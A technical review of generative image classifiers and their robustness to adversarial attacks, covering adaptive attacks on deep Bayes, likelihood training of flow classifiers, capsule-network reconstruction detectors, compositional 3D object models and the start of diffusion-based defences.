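Tramèr and colleagues saw a warning sign in the published results, where even very large perturbations did not reduce accuracy to zero. At a bound of 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can get more than about one in ten right. Yet the simplest attack in the original tests left GBZ with 27.2% accuracy, so the attacks were evidently failing to find perturbations that had to exist.

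They tested GBZ with the KL detector, using bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10. For each class, the program combines four terms: the error in reconstructing the image, the error in predicting the label from the code, and two terms for how probable the code is. Only the label-prediction term differed much between classes. A standard attack on that term alone cut accuracy below 5% on both datasets. This was only slightly below the 5.6% that the original paper had already reported on MNIST, but the drop on CIFAR-10 was large.

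The structure of GBZ suggests why the other terms mattered so little. Its image decoder never sees the label, so it can reconstruct an image about equally well whichever class is being tested. The reconstruction error therefore largely cancels out, as p(x) does, and the result depends mainly on the network that predicts labels from codes, which is discriminative. Although GBZ modelled the whole image, that model had little influence on which label it chose.

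The estimate of the score was also noisy. With only ten random codes per class, the MNIST model misclassified an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could sometimes get a misclassification just by resubmitting the same image. Those rates are hard to reconcile with the roughly 97% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported. Drawing more codes reduces the noise but slows every classification.

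### Features that hide the attack

The KL detector caught only 20% of these first attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though Tramèr and colleagues had not yet tried to evade it. When they did, they fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier and evaded the detector every time.

The weak point was VGG16. The generative model receives only VGG16's features, so it cannot distinguish two images that produce the same ones. A slightly altered picture of one class can have nearly the same features as an ordinary picture of another, and everything computed from those features then looks normal. The marginal and logit detectors, which the attackers did not test, use the same features, so they would probably have detected little. Li and colleagues had warned in an appendix that an attacker might find a small change to the pixels that brought an image's features close to those of the wrong class.

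On MNIST, where the model works on pixels, each adversarial image fooled the classifier and detector in about 90% of runs. The attackers suspected the remaining failures came from the model's randomness. They fixed its random draws, which did not affect its accuracy, and the attack then succeeded on every image.

### Adaptive attacks as a standard of evidence

Deep Bayes was one of thirteen defences in the 2020 study, all from leading machine-learning venues. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every one, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed that the attacks worked. Researchers were testing defences more carefully by then. The share of defences that faced an adaptive attack from their own designers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The tests still fell short, often because designers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and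 colleagues point out that, for any given attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops it without being robust, so they ask designers to find the weakest part of their own system and attack that.

Detectors deserve particular suspicion because a robust detector implies a robust classifier, as Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. If a detector reliably handles every change up to size ε, one can use it to build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the unaltered original is within range. The label is correct because the image found is within ε of the original, where the detector accepts no wrong answers. The search is far too slow to run in practice, but the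 proof helps researchers check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

The deep Bayes results on CIFAR-10 fail the same check. If the KL detector had worked as well as it appeared to at a bound of 0.05, the system would have safely handled about 85% of images, after subtracting those it misclassified or rejected without any attack. That would imply a classifier with about 85% accuracy under attack at a bound of 0.025. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% accuracy under attack at 0.016, an easier bound.

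Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) did not adopt the stricter standard in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*. Their model was again a generative classifier on top of VGG features, but this one also received the original image. They reported more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a strength of 0.05. Their robustness figures are weak evidence, because they tested the model with PGD and a simpler gradient attack, did not try an attack through the features, and did not cite the 2020 break.

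Tramèr and colleagues also argued that no automated tool could replace attacks designed by hand, but that claim has since weakened. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for published defences and asked the agents to break those defences. The best agent succeeded on 21% of the real implementations. In the later conference version, a group of agents together broke 37%.

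### What the attack left open

Tramèr and colleagues say they refuted the evaluations of these defences, but that some versions of the techniques may still improve robustness. They attacked only one of the four generative structures. Not all of the other three use a network to predict the label from the code in the same way, though these three had already done worse than GBZ in most of the original tests. Another of the thirteen defences, which its designers also called a generative classifier, fell only from 55% to 37% on CIFAR-10, but it relied on adversarial training and was less robust than ordinary adversarial training alone.

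There is also some evidence that the generative part of GBZ changed what the classifier learned. Li and colleagues took PGD attacks that had succeeded on one MNIST model and tried them on another. Attacks made for a discriminative model cut DBX's accuracy to about 28%, while attacks made for GBZ left DBX at 76%. If GBZ had worked the same way as DBX, the attacks made for it should have transferred better.

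Tramèr and colleagues left it to readers to find out whether their 2020 attacks work on ABS. ABS has neither of the weak points they exploited in GBZ, since it contains no network that predicts the label and no borrowed features. Each digit also has its own decoder, so reconstruction quality has to determine the predicted label.

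## Flow models on CIFAR-10: why success on MNIST did not carry over

ABS and deep Bayes both did much worse on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs than on MNIST's digits, possibly because both methods approximate the likelihood. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) used a model that computes likelihoods exactly, but their classifier also did far worse on CIFAR-10. They attributed most of the problem to training the model to maximise likelihood.

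### Exact likelihoods from a reversible network

A normalizing flow is a network that converts an image x into a code z through a series of reversible steps. The code has as many numbers as the image, and running the steps backwards restores the image exactly. In a typical step, the network leaves half the numbers unchanged and uses them to compute how to scale and shift the other half. Because the first half is unchanged, the network can recompute the scale and shift and undo them.

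Training arranges the codes into a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, or bell curve. The likelihood of an image then follows from the likelihood of its code:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|

J holds the derivatives of the code with respect to the image. Its determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Fetaya and colleagues turned Glow, a flow model, into a classifier by giving each class its own Gaussian in the space of codes. All ten classes share one network, so the determinant is the same for each class and cancels in Bayes' rule. The classifier therefore picks the class whose Gaussian best fits the image's code.

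### Three bits out of ten thousand

A likelihood can be converted into a file size, because a model that gives an image probability p could in principle compress it to −log₂ p bits. Researchers usually divide this by the number of dimensions to get bits per dimension, where lower is better. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. At 3.47 bits per dimension, the whole image takes about 10,700 bits. Its class label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if the ten classes are equally common.

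Training on likelihood minimises the cost of the image and its label together:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The first term is the 10,700 bits, and the second is 3.3 bits if a model ignores the labels and gives every class a probability of 10%. Predicting the label perfectly would therefore lower the loss by only 0.03%. Modelling fur or sky slightly better can lower it more. Ignoring the labels also keeps the second term at 3.3 bits, while a confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large. On MNIST, where an image takes roughly 970 bits, the label's share of the loss is about ten times as large.

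The results match this account. The table compares training on likelihood alone with two ways of adding a classification loss, which directly rewards a high p(y|x).

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Classification loss added | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
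| Classification loss on a reserved part of the code | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

For the middle row, the researchers divided the image's loss by the number of dimensions but not the label's loss, which gave the label about 3,000 times its usual weight on CIFAR-10. For the last row, they reserved a small part of the latent code for the class and trained it much like the output of a discriminative network.

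Raising accuracy from 56.8% to 84.0% worsened the likelihood by 0.06 bits per dimension, or about 180 bits per image, even though the label carries at most 3.3 bits. The less accurate classifier therefore scores better on likelihood, the measure that training optimises. The problem also affects models other than flows. PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, reached 3.05 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 but classified only 25.5% of the images correctly. A heavily weighted classification loss raised its accuracy to 85.8% but worsened its likelihood to 3.34 bits per dimension.

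### Wrong labels and undetected attacks

A generative classifier can assign a label with high confidence even when the image's likelihood under the other labels is not unusually low. For 99.999% confidence, the image's log-likelihood under the chosen class needs to exceed its log-likelihood under each of the others by only about 20 bits. Log-likelihoods vary far more than that from one photograph to the next, so a picture of a cat paired with the label "dog" is not an outlier. This may help explain why deep Bayes's logit detector, which tests an image's likelihood under the predicted label, detected so few attacks on pictures of aeroplanes and frogs.

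Fetaya and colleagues tested their own detector, which rejects an image if encoding it takes more than 1.4 bits per dimension on MNIST or 4.0 on CIFAR-10. At these thresholds, it accepted every real MNIST test image but rejected 21.4% of the real CIFAR-10 test images.

The researchers used two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to find a small change that makes the classifier mislabel the image. The boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions. It starts from an image the classifier already mislabels and moves step by step towards the original, keeping the label wrong. To adapt the boundary attack to the detector, they treated "non-image" as an eleventh class and started from a real image of the class they wanted the model to output. They adapted Carlini–Wagner by adding a penalty for detection.

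The table shows the share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector. The allowed L2 distance was 1.5 on MNIST and about 0.13 on CIFAR-10. The ranges cover the two models with a classification loss.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, aimed at the classifier only | 0–1% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted to the detector | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary, aimed at the classifier only | 36–43% | 67–72% |
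| Boundary, adapted to the detector | 0% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the adapted boundary attack succeeded every time, while the adapted gradient attack almost always failed. If tested with only the gradient attack, the detector would have appeared to work. Fetaya and colleagues point out that the deep Bayes evaluation did not include the boundary attack.

The adapted attack's 0% success rate on MNIST overstates the model's robustness. The simpler boundary attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on more than a third of MNIST images within the same distance, so undetected adversarial examples existed that the adapted attack failed to find. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the detector was blocking the adapted attack, which has to move from one real image towards another without passing through "non-images". That might be possible on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

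### Blending two images

To check this, they took pairs of real images from different classes and mixed them in varying proportions:

x_α = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀

The experiment used 100 values of α between 0 and 1 for each pair of images. At α = 0.5, the result is a double exposure, and a good model of digits or photographs should assign low probability to it.

On MNIST, the likelihood of a blend of two digits fell as the blend moved away from either real digit. Only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs had every blend above the detection threshold. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted every blend of all 1,179 pairs, although it rejected more than a fifth of the real photographs. The blends were on average slightly more likely than the real images at either end. The predicted class also changed smoothly from one image's class to the other's, without crossing a region of low likelihood.

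This is probably partly because averaging two photographs removes contrast and fine detail, which makes the pixels easier to predict. But averaging two digits produces half-grey strokes, which almost never occur in MNIST. Flows can similarly assign higher likelihoods to whole datasets of unrelated images than to the images they were trained on.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in colour, number of dimensions and difficulty of classification, among other things. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the important difference was how much of the variation in the images is unrelated to the class. In MNIST, the average of all the 1s predicts most of the pixels in a given 1 well. But a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat could show it in many positions and poses, against many backgrounds.

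They tested the idea by replacing the black background of each MNIST digit with a random CIFAR-10 photograph, converted to greyscale. The digits still determined the labels, and their pixels were unchanged. They also made versions with blurred backgrounds to control the amount of irrelevant detail. All the models were trained with the added classification loss.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
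|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Heavily blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
| Slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Sharp backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model was almost as accurate as on plain MNIST, but it no longer assigned low likelihood to blends of two images. The CIFAR-10 model had the same fault. Adding variation unrelated to the class is therefore enough to cause the fault, even without colour or hard-to-recognise objects, and the fault cannot be detected from the model's accuracy.

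Fetaya and colleagues tested these models on blends but not under attack, so their results are only indirect evidence that irrelevant variation helps attacks succeed. The backgrounds were also random with respect to the digits, so the 98% accuracy does not show how the model would have handled a shortcut, such as a background that predicted the digit.

### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can still fool

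One might hope that these failures would disappear as generative models came closer to the true distribution. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a counterexample. It has two equally common classes, A and B, in a space with d dimensions:

- Almost all of class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ. A small fraction, λ_A, lies inside the ball of radius 1.
- Almost all of class B lies in a distant shell between radius 2 and radius 3. A still smaller fraction, λ_B, lies inside the ball.

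Inside the ball, A is more common than B, so the ideal classifier chooses A. The model in the example describes B perfectly but simplifies A by spreading it evenly over everything within radius 1 + Δ. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the model correctly places almost all of A in the thin shell. But it places only a fraction 1/(1 + Δ)^d of A inside the ball, which can be far less than λ_A.

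Suppose d = 200, Δ = 0.1, λ_A = 0.001 and λ_B = 0.00001. Inside the ball, the true odds are 100 to 1 in favour of A. The model puts only about five-billionths of A's probability there, so its odds are about 1,900 to 1 in favour of B. This mistake barely affects the training score, because so few inputs lie inside the ball. On average, the model needs about 0.008 bits more per input than a perfect one.

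An attacker can take almost any input from class A, nearly half of all inputs, and move it inwards by no more than 0.1. The correct answer is still A, but the model classifies it as B with near certainty. A likelihood threshold doesn't help, because the model assigns a higher density to points inside the ball than to points in the shell. Fetaya and colleagues prove that the same construction works if there are enough dimensions, however small the attacker's step and the allowed gap between the model and the true distribution.

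The example avoids a weakness of the concentric-spheres experiment by Gilmer and colleagues. The two classes in that experiment never overlap, so any imperfect model is infinitely far from the true distribution by one standard measure. The experiment also left open whether a generative model would assign low probability to the inputs it misclassifies.

The shells, however, are a constructed example that places the model's one flaw right next to half the data. The proof gives no evidence that photographs have this geometry or that training tends to produce such flaws. It shows that a close fit to the data does not guarantee robustness in general. The minimum attack size for ABS does not depend on such a guarantee.

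### Buying accuracy with a label term

The low accuracy proved easier to fix than the lack of robustness. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues, 2020) attributes the low accuracy to likelihood training, which pulls each image's code towards the centre of its own class's Gaussian but never pushes it away from the other centres. The centres then tend to collapse together, and the flow models images largely independently of their class.

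Their remedy starts from the information bottleneck, the principle that a code should keep what helps to predict the label and discard the rest. A flow discards nothing, so they add a tiny amount of noise to the image to make the principle applicable. After some derivation, the loss becomes

−log p(x) / D − γ log p(y|x)

where D is the number of dimensions and γ sets the weight of the label. On CIFAR-10, plain likelihood training corresponds to a γ of about 0.0003. At γ = 1, the formula is almost identical to the classification loss that Fetaya and colleagues had added, so the bottleneck supplies a justification more than a new method.

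On CIFAR-10, Ardizzone and colleagues reached 38.3% accuracy at 4.81 bits per dimension with plain likelihood training. Setting γ to 1 raised accuracy to 89.7%, at 5.25 bits per dimension. Training on the label term alone gave 91.3%, but the likelihood worsened sharply, to 17.3 bits per dimension. A comparable discriminative network reached 93.5%.

The label term is the ordinary discriminative loss, so giving it more weight may restore the incentive to use whichever cue separates the classes most easily. Samples from the γ = 1 flow are weak evidence of this. Those for the frog class showed only texture and no frog, and Ardizzone and colleagues infer that the model recognised frogs by texture alone.

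*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to ImageNet. It reported accuracies from 67.3%, with the least weight on the label, to 76.3%, with the label term alone, compared with 77.4% for a standard discriminative network. The generative versions were no better at classifying blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs. On a standard measure of error for such images, where lower is better, the most generative classifier scored 98.5 and the discriminative network 78.2. Attacks had to change images about twice as much to fool the flows, but they still succeeded.

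These ImageNet accuracies may not be reliable. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce them in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, but the 67.3% model reached only 25.3%, and four of the models in between scored below 1%. Only the version trained on the label term alone came close to its published accuracy, and that version is hardly generative. Their own flow classifier reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10 at 3.95 bits per dimension, but they too trained it with a classification loss.

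### What better generative models changed

Flows have improved greatly since 2019. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced TARFlow, which set a record for likelihood on small ImageNet images. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) still train TARFlow's successor on likelihood and report competitive image quality in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*.

Better likelihoods have not made class information much more prominent. In *Flowing Backwards* (2025), Chen, Xu and colleagues used TARFlow to classify ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, with 40.0% accuracy. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes 10 bits, still a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands needed to encode such a picture. They estimated the best class from a single gradient instead of computing all 1,000 likelihoods, so the full calculation might give a different figure. In a version for larger pictures,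 accuracy fell from 46.0% to 40.2% later in training, while the generated images improved. Training the 64 × 64 model to match the features of an existing vision model raised its accuracy to 57.0% and also improved its images, so good generation and good classification need not conflict.

The same weakness may affect models that predict an image piece by piece. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, cite Fetaya and colleagues' argument as a possible reason for the disappointing accuracy of their first version. They fine-tuned the model to raise each image's likelihood under the right label and lower it under wrong ones. With this and other changes, its accuracy came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's on 100 ImageNet classes. However, they did not find the robustness to distribution shift that others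 had reported for diffusion classifiers.

Diffusion models weaken the case against likelihood training. Most are trained on denoising error rather than likelihood, so the bits argument applies to them less directly. But Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, trained a closely related model to maximise likelihood, with no classification loss, and reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension. The label's 3.3 bits are a weak incentive, but a sufficiently good model can evidently still learn from them. The blending failure also disappeared, with blends of 500 pairs of images generally less likely than the real photographs.

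The model was not robust. Under a gradient attack with standard bounds, it misclassified all 216 images that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. On corrupted images it was more accurate than a discriminative network (76.2% against 74.4%), but only because of the noisy images, and such models are trained to remove noise. Without those images, it was less accurate (75.7% against 80.2%). High likelihood between the classes therefore cannot be the only reason generative classifiers fail under attack.

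Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why ABS resisted attacks and their model did not, both familiar from ABS and deep Bayes. Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between photographs, and their model's code, like a flow's, is as large as the image.

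## Classifiers that rebuild the object: capsule networks and 3D object models

Capsule networks describe the object in an image with a code smaller than the image, but they still compare pixels. A family of 3D and part-based models instead compares features that a trained network extracts from the image.

### Redrawing the input from one capsule

A capsule outputs a vector, or list of numbers, instead of the single number that a unit in an ordinary network outputs. The vector's length indicates whether something is present, and its direction describes properties such as pose. The top layer has a capsule for each class, and the network picks the class with the longest vector. A decoder then redraws the image from that capsule's vector, with the other classes' vectors set to zero. Training penalises both wrong labels and reconstruction error, so the vector has to encode details of the particular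 object as well as its class.

In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) used the decoder to detect attacks. If an attacker makes the network label a 4 as a 3, the decoder's reconstruction from the capsule for 3 usually matches the image poorly. Their detector rejects an image if its L2 distance from the reconstruction exceeds that of 95% of ordinary validation images, so it also rejects about 5% of ordinary images.

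A capsule network assigns a label first and needs only one reconstruction, so it is much faster than ABS, which reconstructs the image under every class before assigning a label. But the capsule network's label comes from a discriminative network, and the generative part can only be used to reject it.

The detector worked well against standard attacks. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) reports that PGD made the capsule network output the attacker's chosen digit on 86% of MNIST images, but the detector caught all of these cases. The strongest standard attack, an untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack for which any wrong digit counted as a success, fooled both the classifier and the detector on 19% of images.

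The detector also flagged the network's mistakes on foggy and frosted digits, though it could not correct them. The network misread 83.7% of the foggy digits, compared with about 66% for two convolutional networks with similar decoders. Fog had also hurt ABS.

### An attack on the detector

Both teams also attacked their own detectors. Qin and colleagues alternated between changing the pixels to make the classifier mislabel the image and changing them to bring the image closer to its reconstruction. They tuned the balance between these steps separately for each model and dataset to get as many images as possible past the detector.

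The table gives the share of images on which the attack fooled the classifier and, after the slash, the share on which it also evaded the detector. One convolutional network redraws the image from units assigned to the predicted class, and the other uses its whole last hidden layer. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers.

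| Dataset and attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, class units only | Convolutional, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, chosen class | 50.7% / 33.7% | 98.6% / 68.1% | 95.5% / 71.2% |
| MNIST, any wrong class | 88.1% / 37.9% | 99.4% / 87.7% | 95.1% / 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, chosen class | 53.7% / 29.8% | 89.8% / 84.4% | 94.6% / 88.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, any wrong class | 84.9% / 75.5% | 91.5% / 86.0% | 98.9% / 90.0% |
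| SVHN, chosen class | 82.0% / 79.2% | 99.0% / 97.9% | 99.5% / 99.3% |
| SVHN, any wrong class | 98.9% / 97.5% | 99.9% / 99.5% | 100.0% / 99.9% |

The capsule network did best in every row, but its detector was almost useless on house numbers. Like Zimmermann and colleagues, Qin and colleagues blame pixel distance. They also doubt that it makes sense to redraw a whole photograph from the code for one object when the photograph contains other things.

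The advantage may not come from the capsules themselves. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested capsule networks on geometrically transformed images and overlapping digits, among other things. They found that two components many considered essential, including the routing between capsules, could reduce robustness, and that simple convolutional networks did better overall. These tests were not adversarial attacks, so the results don't contradict the table, but they weaken the case for the architecture.

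### When the attack redraws the digit

Many of the images that got past the capsule network's detector had visibly changed. In random samples of successful attacks on SVHN house numbers aimed at the label 0, many of the images looked like a 0. This rarely happened with the convolutional networks. If an altered house number looks like a 0, classifying it as 0 is not obviously a mistake. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the capsule network succeeded mostly between classes that look alike.

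Frosst and colleagues had noticed the same effect in 2018, but their attack took 100 steps of 0.01, enough in principle to turn a black pixel white. The later samples are better evidence because each pixel could change by at most 25/255, or about 0.1.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, set out to produce this outcome. They trained the capsule network to give each reconstruction the same label as the original image and added two detectors. One rejects an image if another class's capsule reconstructs it better than the predicted class's capsule. The other rejects it if the network labels the reconstruction differently from the image.

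They then had five people label each SVHN image that had fooled the classifier and all three detectors. For attacks built on a copy of the network, without access to the original's parameters, people agreed on the attacker's target digit in 69.7% of cases, compared with 14.3% for a standard convolutional network. But these attacks fooled the capsule classifier in only 29% to 37% of attempts, so the 69.7% applies to a minority of attempts. Attacks with full access to the network succeeded more often, but their images resembled the target digit less often.

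On CIFAR-10, the altered images did not reliably look like the target class. But the detectors let through only 28.9% of adaptive attacks at a bound of 8/255, while two earlier detectors let through about 98%. By Tramèr's argument, this result implies a classifier with about 59% accuracy under attack at 4/255. That is well below the best classifiers of 2021, so the result passes the plausibility check that deep Bayes failed.

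However, the attack may have been too weak. It tried to force a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error. Its best version did not try to evade one of the three detectors, because doing so made the attack less successful. As with deep Bayes, the search may have been bad at combining its goals.

### Fitting an object to a feature map

A convolutional network turns an image into a feature map, a coarse grid of vectors that each describe one part of the image. The front wheels of a red car and a blue car can have similar vectors, so a model that predicts these vectors doesn't have to account for paint color.

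*NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) uses this idea to estimate which way an object is facing. It represents the object as a 3D mesh or a plain box, with a feature vector stored at each of roughly 1,200 points. Given a photograph and the object's category, NeMo projects the mesh onto the feature map in 144 different poses and measures how far the stored features are from the observed ones. It then adjusts the best pose's angles by gradient descent to reduce the error. The plain boxes worked slightly better than the detailed meshes, perhaps because simplifying the meshes had removed parts of the objects.

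A separate background model handles anything in front of the object. At each position inside the object's projected outline, the classifier uses whichever model, object or background, fits the feature better. If a tree hides a car's door, the background model accounts for the tree, and the rest of the car still determines the pose. ABS had no such alternative, which is probably why a stripe across a digit hurt its performance so much.

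Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already used this approach for classification. Their CompositionalNets contain flat templates that record which features to expect at each position, with four templates per class for different viewpoints. Five "occluder" models, learned from images without the objects of interest, compete with the templates:

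score(y) = Σ_i max(object_y,i , occluder_i)

The sum runs over positions i in the feature map. All classes share the occluder models, so a position where an occluder model fits better than the template for every class adds the same amount to every score and cancels out. The classifier can therefore ignore scenery directly, but only if the templates contain none. Each template covers the whole feature map and can learn to associate boats with water. A longer paper under the same title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found that detecting partly hidden objects reliably required separate representations of the object and its surroundings.

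*NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined the 3D boxes with classification. It has a box for each class, with about 1,100 feature vectors on its surface, and a shared set of background features. To classify an image, it compares each position in the feature map with all the vectors on a class's box and keeps the best match, or uses a background feature if that fits better. It ignores where on the box the match lies, and searches for a pose only after choosing the class. Classification takes about 0.01 seconds, while NeMo's search takes about 8 seconds. The drawback of this faster method is that NOVUM recognises an object from a collection of matching parts without checking whether they fit together.

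### Hidden objects and unusual scenes

CompositionalNets classified vehicles partly hidden by other objects much more accurately than VGG16, the network that supplied their features. On photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, both models were about 99% accurate when nothing blocked the vehicle. When 60% to 80% of the vehicle was hidden, accuracy fell to 63.0% for VGG16 and 86.3% for the CompositionalNet. Pasting artificial obstacles into the training images raised these figures to 80.8% and 90.4%. The test had only 73 photographs with this much of the vehicle hidden, so the remaining gap is seven images.

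NeMo's advantage was smaller. With 60% to 80% of the object hidden, its best version estimated the pose to within 30 degrees for 47.1% of images, compared with 43.1% for the better of two ResNet-50 networks. Within 10 degrees, the figures were 17.8% and 9.9%.

CAVE, a successor to NOVUM, replaces the thousands of feature vectors with a smaller set of "concepts", such as a bicycle's wheel. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025) compared CAVE with discriminative methods designed to be interpretable. The strongest of these methods on shifted images was a label-free concept bottleneck, which scores an image on a list of concepts written by a language model and predicts the class from those scores.

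The table combines results from the NOVUM and CAVE papers. The first four columns show accuracy by how much of the object is hidden, measured on PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs of 12 kinds of manufactured object. OOD-CV contains objects with unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings or weather.

| Model | None hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 93.8% | 77.8% | 45.2% | 51.4% |
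| Swin-T | 99.4% | 93.6% | 77.5% | 46.2% | 64.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4% | 95.3% | 81.3% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 94.7% | 80.3% | 49.4% | 59.0% |
| NOVUM | 99.5% | 97.2% | 88.3% | 59.2% | 85.2% |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 98.4% | 89.5% | 68.7% | 40.9% | 83.6% |
| CAVE | 99.4% | 96.9% | 86.6% | 54.7% | 81.4% |

The advantage on hidden objects holds against every discriminative model in the table, but the advantage on OOD-CV is less certain. In the NOVUM paper, NOVUM beat the best discriminative network by 21 percentage points, but two years later the concept bottleneck came within two points of NOVUM and beat CAVE. The other discriminative methods that Pham and colleagues built on ResNet-50 reached between 63% and 76%, well above the 51.4% in the table. The original comparison networks were probably weaker than they could have been, unless the two papers ran the test differently.

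NOVUM and CAVE also need the object's 3D pose for every training image. Jesslen and colleagues trained their comparison networks to predict pose as well, so those networks had the same labels. But NOVUM uses the pose to identify which parts of the image belong to the object, while the other networks had to learn this without being given it. This extra information about the object's location could account for some of NOVUM's robustness to unusual surroundings. Beery, Van Horn and Perona had reduced their network's errors by cropping each picture to the animal.

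More recent work suggests that a model can handle moderate occlusion without such a background model. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) describes a pose estimator trained on images with random patches covered. When estimating a pose, it discards matches between the image and the object that are inconsistent with the rest. It was the most accurate method tested on PASCAL3D+ with up to 40% of the object hidden, but fell behind at 60% to 80%. The methods differed in training data and image resolution, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the differences in accuracy.

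### Weaknesses inherited from the features

A model of features can't be trained exactly like a model of pixels. Pixels are fixed, but a network trained only to make its own features predictable could output the same vector everywhere and score perfectly. NeMo and NOVUM therefore use contrastive training, which pushes apart the features of different object parts and of the background. NOVUM also pushes apart the features of different classes. NOVUM's score has the form of a likelihood, but it is computed over features that the network learned in order to tell classes apart.

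Much of the performance comes from these features. Removing NeMo's background model lowered its 30-degree accuracy on the most heavily hidden objects from 47.1% to 44.4%, while replacing its contrastively trained features with those of a standard ImageNet network lowered it to 26.9%. Accuracy also depends on which layer the features come from. When other objects hid 60% to 80% of a vehicle in PASCAL3D+, a CompositionalNet was 72.8% accurate with VGG16's last block of features and 88.1% accurate with the block before it. This is probably because later features draw on a larger area of the image, so an obstacle also corrupts the features of visible parts nearby.

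The only adversarial tests used attacks that suit the design of CompositionalNets. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) attacked these networks with visible patches, choosing the patches' texture and position by querying the model. A patch covering 10% of the image fooled VGG16 on 91.6% of the PASCAL3D+ images it had classified correctly. The rate was 34.2% for an adversarially trained VGG16 and 7.8% for the CompositionalNet. Splitting the same area into eight patches raised the CompositionalNet's rate to 49.2%.

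On German traffic signs, which often differ only in a digit, the CompositionalNet was 61.7% accurate without any attack, compared with 95.2% for VGG16. Cosgrove and colleagues raised the CompositionalNet's accuracy to 93.0% by making its features more specific to each class and using an ordinary network's answer whenever that network was confident. But these changes also raised the success rate of single-patch attacks from 23.7% to 64.4%, which was still lower than the 79.9% against the adversarially trained network.

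The occluder model can discard a patch because a patch is a kind of obstacle. It has nothing to discard when a faint change is spread across the whole image, and such a change can make the features of one class resemble those of another, as in the attack on deep Bayes through VGG16. Neither Cosgrove and colleagues nor the main experiments on CompositionalNets, NeMo, NOVUM and CAVE tested such changes.

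## Diffusion models as a defence against adversarial attacks

Defences built on diffusion models face faint changes spread across the whole image, a kind of attack that the tests of part-based models left out. There are two such defences. In purification, a diffusion model cleans the image and an ordinary discriminative classifier then labels it. In a diffusion classifier, the diffusion model itself chooses the label by comparing denoising errors between classes. Only the second is a generative classifier. It has better published results, but outside researchers have tested fewer attacks on it.

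### Cleaning the image first

Two early purifiers, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, relied on the same conjecture as deep Bayes, that adversarial examples lie off the surface of realistic images. PixelDefend looks near the input for an image that a pixel-by-pixel generative model finds more probable. Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a generative adversarial network can produce. (Such a network learns to generate images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.)

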